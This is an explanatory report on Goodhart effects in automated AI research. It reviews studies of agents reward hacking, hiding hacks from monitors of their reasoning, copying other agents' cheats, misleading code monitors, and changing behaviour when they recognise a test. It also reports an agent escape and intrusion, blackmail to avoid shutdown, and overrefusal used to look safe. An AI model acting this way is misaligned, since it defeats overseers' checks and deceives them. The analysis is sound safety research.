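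If the system can only choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, because the harmful trades may not be on the list. Restricting what a proposer can change may therefore help as much as improving the proxy. Validation accuracy may be adequate for choosing among five learning rates but fail badly once an agent can rewrite the whole data pipeline. The theorem shows that harmful trades exist, but not how easily a search will find one.

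### Heavy-tailed errors

The harm a search does depends on how large the errors in the score can get. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer slowly, as with wealth, and light-tailed if they become rarer very fast, as with height.

A very high score requires a very high true value or a very large error. If true values are light-tailed and errors are heavy-tailed, a large error becomes a much more likely explanation than a high true value as the score rises. The true value of the top scorers then falls back towards the average, erasing the gain from the search. Kwa and colleagues proved a version of this for reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward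 while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimization raises the true value.

A single kind of exploit can produce a similar effect over a range of scores. In the earlier example, true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, errors had a standard deviation of 3.5, and the average true effect was zero. The similar effect appears there if one proposal in 1,000 contains an exploit that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its true value.

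| Score of at least | Share that are exploits | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 13% | 2.4 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.6 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 selects better proposals, but at 15 most of the selected proposals are exploits. In a batch of 1,000 proposals, the top-ranked proposal will be an exploit about 60% of the time. A gain much larger than any honest work has produced should therefore prompt an inspection before anyone builds on it.

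The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, so the theorem describes a possible failure rather than the usual result of training. Research loops may be more exposed to this failure, because a broken scoring program can return almost any number and an agent that writes code can accidentally break one in many ways.

### Measuring the turning point

The rise and fall in the table also appears in experiments. The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A reward model scores replies, usually after training on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the large model. The proxy's score kept rising,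 while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

In one method, the language model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks the best. The gain in the large model's score closely followed

*R(d) = d(α − βd)*,

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the model's output from its original distribution (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d = α/2β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. For this method *d²* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so going from 10 replies to 1,000 only about doubles *d*, from 1.2 to 2.4. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *d(α − β* ln *d)*. Larger proxies with more training data could withstand more optimization.

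Later work tried to move the peak. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) scored replies with several reward models and gave weight to the most pessimistic ones. This method nearly eliminated the decline when it was used to choose the best of *n* replies. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using a group of reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models in a group can make the same mistake. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

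These experiments could locate the peak because they compared the proxy with a trusted score. That score also came from a model, so the peak may not be exactly where human judges would have placed it. A research loop without an oracle has only the proxy score, which keeps rising.

### How each kind of test loses force

Metamorphic, differential and mutation testing all supply evidence without a correct answer, but a search can exploit the gap in each of them.

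| Test | What a search can settle on | Evidence that would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic | A system that satisfies the relation without having the property | Some cases with known answers |
| Differential | A wrong answer that both systems or judges accept | A check that uses different evidence |
| Mutation | An exploit unlike any that testers planted | Exploits from new sources |

Suppose half of all proposed changes are faulty, and a set of metamorphic relations catches 60% of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. If each change gets one try, 29% of those that pass are faulty. Now suppose the proposer can rewrite and resubmit a rejected change, for up to five tries in all, and each version of a faulty change has a 40% chance of passing. About 92% of the faulty changes eventually pass, and 48% of the accepted ones are faulty. The same relations are now almost useless,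 since 50% would be faulty with no testing. A proposer that trains directly on the relations, as one of the weak-to-strong methods did with swap consistency, can learn to pass them without relying on chance.

The more mistakes the two sides of a differential test share, the easier the test is to exploit. In the earlier example, two independent judges that each miss 10% of faults both miss the same fault 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they do so 5.5% of the time. Over 20 attempts to get a faulty change accepted, the chance of at least one success is 18% with independent judges and 68% with correlated ones. Comparison with a trusted reference holds up best. A kernel that must reproduce exact outputs on unseen inputs, without access to the reference's answers, has few ways to pass except by computing them.

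Mutation testing becomes less reliable under search because the search changes the mix of faults. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of exploits of the kinds that testers planted and 20% of all others, and 90% of exploits are of the planted kinds. The monitor catches 87.5% of all exploits, but 64% of the exploits it misses are of the other kinds. If the loop builds on the missed exploits and new exploits resemble them, the monitor will catch only 47% of the next generation, while its mutation score stays at 95%.

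Warnings to agents may have the same weakness. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable exploits to command-line tasks and tests whether instructions prevent only the exploits they name or also ones they don't. A team that tests only exploits named in the instructions cannot tell whether its agents have become more honest or have just learned to avoid those exploits.

### How often agents exploit their tests

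Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, measured how often agents engage in reward hacking without being asked to. They gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, with one session per task of up to 40 steps or an hour. They told the agents to reach a pass mark, and neither requested nor forbade reward hacking. An AI evaluator, aided by automatic checks, then read each full session.

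It found 105 hacks, and every model hacked at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on open-ended tasks, where the agent ran more of the research process itself, and 2.9% on narrow tasks that required a specific working program. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. The absence of hacks on narrow coding problems is therefore weak evidence that a model won't hack when it also designs the experiment and writes the report.

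Hacks also tended to come late. In the 51 sessions where the researchers could identify when the hacking began, the median start was 71% of the way through, so short trials would miss many hacks. The verdicts come from a model and could be wrong in either direction, and explicit rules against hacking might have lowered the rates. In later experiments, Huang and colleagues found that automated review weakens when agents can repeatedly try to pass it.

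*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a task close to the work that automated AI researchers do. An agent gets a small language model, one powerful processor, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. The overall result covers four models and seven benchmarks. The agent may not train on the test data or submit a different model. If an AI judge detects either violation, the agent gets the original model's score.

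*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents broke both rules. It also suggests that several very specific rules in the instructions may have been added in response to cheating in early trials. If so, the benchmark developed as evaluators usually do when agents optimize against them, with each rule added only after somebody noticed an exploit.

Resetting a cheater's score to the starting point is a mild penalty. Suppose honest work adds 5 points and a successful cheat adds 40. Cheating then scores higher on average if the judge misses more than one cheat in eight. If a loop repeats the run and keeps the best score, even a judge that misses only 2% of cheats will let through at least one in 20 about a third of the time. Ending the search after a detected cheat would remove the advantage of repeated attempts.

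Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

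| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of proposer matters, but a low cheating rate per run does not make a long search safe. At 0.8% per run, a search with 150 independent runs would include at least one cheat about 70% of the time. The rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios and may not carry over to research. A model may also behave differently when nobody is measuring it. In a small and tentative test (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*), Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% after a line in the prompt revealed that the task measured agent behavior.

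More optimization does not always bring more hacking, and in the self-improvement run by Srikanth and colleagues the measured rate fell.

### Penalties that remove the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Developers could try to discourage shortcuts by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions one. In one small training run at Google, a penalty of this kind was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning.

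Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

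If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46. Those mentioned openly would fall from 89 to 80, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although one pair of small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025, in which agents under strong optimization kept hacking but stopped revealing it to a monitor whose verdict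 counted towards their reward.

A research loop can apply the same pressure without any training. If the loop keeps whatever changes a judge approves after reading the proposer's report, it favours reports that leave out problems with the changes.

Asking the agent whether it cheated does not solve this problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models that had tried to cheat did not reliably admit it, and that they described the cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

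### Exploits that spread between agents

The calculation at the start of this section treated proposals as independent, but agents often read each other's work, so one exploit can make the next more likely.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent was given a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

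When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Agents in teams shared a record that listed each member's code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents did. Almost every automated research loop has a similar acceptance rule.

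An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected". One explanation is that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission. Another is that the record shows them a method that passes the tests when every honest attempt has failed, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

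Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw six neighbours' code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall rate to 12%.

These results may not generalise far, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

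Something similar happened during actual research when Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found an exploit in the grader, and it spread within 27 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). In all, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

A shared record lets agents build on each other's discoveries, and isolating the agents would lose that benefit. A less disruptive precaution is to remove detected exploits from the record instead of leaving them there with a label. The loop should also recheck any work that builds on them.

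### What the defenses assume

Huang and colleagues recommend keeping metrics outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently. This protects against tampering if the separation holds, but it may not. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Even perfect separation doesn't stop an agent from finding a shortcut that the evaluator rewards.

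Private tests depend on the items staying secret and on the general type of test not being enough to exploit them. Gray Swan keeps its items private to keep them out of training data. Replacing the items also prevents a search from accumulating knowledge about particular ones. But new items block a shortcut only if they change whatever the shortcut depends on. A person or program has to guess what that is, and the researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment had not foreseen their agents' shortcuts.

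Limited feedback makes it harder to learn about a test through repeated attempts, as long as the proposer has no other source of information about the test and agents who share results are treated as one proposer. It doesn't protect against exploits found by accident. The 63% chance at the start of this section would be the same if the proposer never saw a score, because the loop would still select the exploit.

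Selecting less aggressively can also help. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2016, choose at random from the top-scoring proposals instead of always taking the top one. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 proposals picks an exploit about 1% of the time, compared with 60% for always taking the top scorer. The average true gain is about 1.7 points instead of 1.5. Without exploits, taking the top scorer would be better, with an average gain of about 3.2. The method depends on exploits being rare among the proposals. If a tenth of them contain the exploit, they will fill most of the top 100.

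### The Darwin and Red Queen Gödel Machines

The defenses described so far either keep the evaluator fixed or replace its test items while people maintain it. Some researchers have instead tried to improve the evaluator along with the agent.

Their work follows the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and scores them with a fixed evaluator. In each round, it picks one agent, has it edit its own code, and runs the new version on programming problems. Versions that work join the archive even if they score poorly, because their descendants may do better. The system raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

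In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the detection of false reports instead of preventing them. The team could see this because the archive preserved every change.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change too, under strict conditions. They started from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that chooses which agent to modify by how well that agent and its descendants have scored. Their own system divides the search into periods called epochs:

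1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades every agent, so that the scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on an anchor. This is a fixed set of cases with trusted labels, such as human grades for Olympiad proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it has a higher cautious score on the anchor.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because the two standards are not comparable.

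With *S* successes and *F* failures, the cautious score is a low percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 cases scores 64%, while one that is right on 85 of 100 scores 78%. This keeps a new evaluator from winning by luck on a handful of cases.

The paper also limits how much worse a new evaluator can be. Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within *η* of it. If the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

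*Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η*,

since each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most *η*. If the estimates are accurate to 3 points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse.

But this guarantee covers only the anchor. Relying on it more broadly assumes that the trusted labels are right and that an evaluator that judges the anchor cases well will also judge the agents' next outputs well. The agents are under pressure to produce whatever the evaluator overrates, so their outputs may become less and less like the anchor cases. The evaluators are also now optimizing against the anchor, which can become less reliable with repeated use, like any other held-out test.

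Iacob and colleagues partly address the change in output. In some experiments, they collected papers and code changes that an earlier evaluator, since replaced, had accepted, and rewarded later evaluators for rejecting them. This produced paper reviewers that were equally strict with human and machine writing. The method assumes that most of the collected work was bad, since otherwise the reward would favour harshness. The labelled cases in the anchor partly guard against this.

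The coding results are the most persuasive because they were decided by executable tests that the search had never used. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI judges decided what to accept, so the papers may be better or the writers may have learned what AI reviewers like. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge account of the project, calls the work preliminary and notes that longer searches are needed to show how far the method can scale.

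Longer searches would also be a harder test of the evaluator, which is fixed between checkpoints and can be exploited by agents during that time. More frequent checkpoints would give agents less time to exploit it but would make the anchor unreliable sooner. The system spaces its checkpoints further and further apart to limit how much old work it has to rescore, so each frozen evaluator is exposed to more optimization than the one before.

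## Why safety gains are harder to confirm than capability gains

An agent that solves a hard programming problem in a fair test has shown that it can solve such problems, and no later failure changes that. Good behavior in a test establishes much less. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer in 500 invented scenarios may still blackmail one in the next, or do something equally bad that nobody thought to test for.

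A developer can demonstrate an ability by finding only some conditions in which the model succeeds. Safety is harder to demonstrate because the developer has to show that the model won't misbehave in any of the conditions it is likely to meet, and a single bad case refutes this.

Capabilities have the same problem, since it would be just as hard to confirm that a model never makes an arithmetic mistake. And some safety gains are easy to confirm. If a model gives in to a user's false belief in 40% of conversations and a change lowers this to 20%, about 80 conversations with each version will usually reveal the difference. Gains are harder to confirm when the failures are rare and serious. Failing at one coding task in 1,000 is excellent, but an agent that deletes records to hide its mistakes in one task in 1,000 will do so 1,000 times a day if people give it a million tasks a day.

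### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

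*p ≈ 3/n*.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Comparing two versions takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 47,000 trials of each version. Detecting that a change has halved a 50% error rate on a capability test, with the same chance of success, takes about 55 questions per version. A loop that can score a change to a model's mathematics in minutes may therefore be unable to run enough trials to score a change to the model's rare misbehavior.

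These figures also assume that the trials are independent and that the judge reading the transcripts catches every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings of each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent trials, and the true failure rate could be almost 10%. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Testers can learn more from each trial by looking for situations where failure is likely, as audits for hidden objectives do, but then the share of failures no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use.

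### Models that recognize tests

The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes nine tests in ten, its measured failure rate will be 0.1%. If a change to its training then lets it recognize 99 tests in 100, the measured rate will fall to 0.01%. This looks like a tenfold gain in safety, but the model still misbehaves in 1% of real tasks.

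Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues report that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests after they trained it not to act covertly. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments that varied this belief showed that it made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that this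 belief explained part of the fall. Claude Fable 5.2 likewise cheated less in a small 2026 test when the prompt revealed the task's purpose.

A tester can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with that ability could presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it.

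### Automated work on ten alignment failures

These difficulties matter for automated research because agents have begun to propose safety training as well as capability improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures (ways a model acts against what its developers or users want) that already had benchmarks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

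In each attempt, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it scored. A monitor checked the code for forbidden steps, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored it.

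For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

*share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*,

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its total is zero. An agent therefore could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

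Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The table gives the best method's score on the benchmarks used in the search, from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test | Gap closed in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Text adventure games | 96% |
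| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false under pressure | New situations that reward lying | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it processes | Agents that use tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | New tricks | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people | 60% |
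| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Another law, from the same benchmark | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | Other games from the same benchmark | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions | 39% |
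| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback over a false premise | 26% |

Most of the percentages are the best of roughly 150 attempts, so they partly reflect luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The held-out results are stronger evidence, because for all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen only about one time in 1,000. Some of these tests are more demanding than others, though. Moving from chat to agents that use tools is a bigger step than moving to other games from the same collection.

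### Petri audits and the human comparison

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of the chosen one. For that test, they used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the target model, trying to elicit the bad behavior. A judge model then scores the worst behavior in the conversation, here from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

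The chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure, whether conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and did the same for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Nobody had used these audits to choose a method, so the results are good evidence that the training changed more than the benchmark scores.

However, the size of the gain on benchmarks did not always carry over to the audits. Chen and colleagues give detailed audit scores for two failures. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, even though the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales are not equivalent, but someone who saw only the benchmark results would have expected a much more honest model.

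Methods from the middle of the leaderboard also did nearly as well in these audits as the winners. On deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner. The final increases in leaderboard score may have come mostly from luck or adaptation to the benchmarks, or real gains may become harder to find. Chen and colleagues leave this open because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

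The auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents and their monitors were also Claude models, so a fault that Claude models tend to overlook could have passed every check.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%.

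But the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could learn from well over a hundred. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, which can happen if a method fails to improve just one of the benchmarks. A person who saw that score could have tried to fix the problem. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents. They take the results as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The agents seem able to choose their own starting points, since 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 that did not.

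### What the safeguards could miss

A model can look safer because it has become less capable or less willing to help, so the evaluator also tested general ability. It used 300 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

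This is a weak check because a method could do considerable damage and still pass. With 200 prompts and a score between 60% and 80%, each interval extends 5.5 to 6.8 points on either side, so the two will overlap unless the score drops by about 11 to 13 points.

Some of the methods probably reduced capability. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the mathematics score fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. Chen and colleagues point out that each drop in instruction-following was within the margin of error, and that the check was meant to rule out a collapse, not to certify that nothing had changed. But ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The ten cases share five models, so a baseline score that was high by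 chance could explain two or three of the drops, but hardly all ten. The later version of the paper claims that the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualifier missing from the first version's abstract.

The check accepts a method unless there is clear evidence of damage, so a damaging method is more likely to pass when the test is smaller. The check could instead accept a method only if the results rule out a loss larger than some agreed limit. If that limit is 3 points and the two versions differ on 20% of prompts, the test would need about 1,400 prompts to give a method that does no damage an 80% chance of passing.

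Using several benchmarks was a more successful safeguard. Agents that never see the test questions can still overfit a benchmark, because scores alone can lead a search towards its peculiarities. Chen and colleagues argue that such overfitting is impossible, but their own experiment shows it. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark as its target, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average improvement on the others.

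A second monitor checked for cheating after the runs and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approves code. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

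The true number may be higher, since the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, which also ran the agents. On HackBench, a different task, that model found only about 55% of the faulty commands in an average record. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because cheating still tends to show in the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

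### When the audit becomes the target

In some later runs, Petri was no longer an independent test because the agents were optimizing for its scores. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once, and Petri scored each trained model on 548 conversations. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. The agents improved the audit scores, but confirming that the models became safer would require a test the agents had not optimized for.

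The agents soon found that refusing more requests is an easy way to look safe. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected any method that clearly increased the model's refusals of harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected for the smaller model, 69 failed that check. The highest-scoring one had more than twice the winning method's score.

Search also pushes the winning method close to such a limit. For the larger model, the winner passed the refusal check by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale, far less than the measurement error. Selection can therefore bias this check too, because a method that refuses slightly too often may pass by luck and then win. The researchers also rejected methods that seemed to make a model more aware of being tested, but the judge could detect this awareness only from the audit conversations.

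The most ambitious trial had the same weakness. Developers may one day want to use a model they already trust to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies.

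In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

The result is striking for so little data, but the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on an audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The 72% did not come from that search, so the true difference between the models could be larger than 7 points. The efficiency figure is also generous, because the trial addressed and measured only ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

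They list other limits to all their experiments. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes half an hour to test, but not if each takes a week. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise.

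### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic had already seen that a gain on one safety test can be misleading. In 2025, its researchers put models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training this behavior away. It mostly used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have learned about the scenarios from that training.

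Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas that resembled the test, each with a response in which the model behaved well. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the model's ethical reasoning, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

A research loop would have accepted this last change, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. The test is then no longer useful as a warning of misalignment.

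Another dataset did better on the wider audit. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. In the test, by contrast, the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice data lowered misbehavior on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The quality of the explanations seems to have been important, because misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely.

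Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, since the advice data also covered different situations and the best test-like data contained reasoning too. But it shows why a safety gain is more convincing when the training looks nothing like the test. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This partly addresses a limit Chen and colleagues mention, though they were concerned about reinforcement learning on other tasks.

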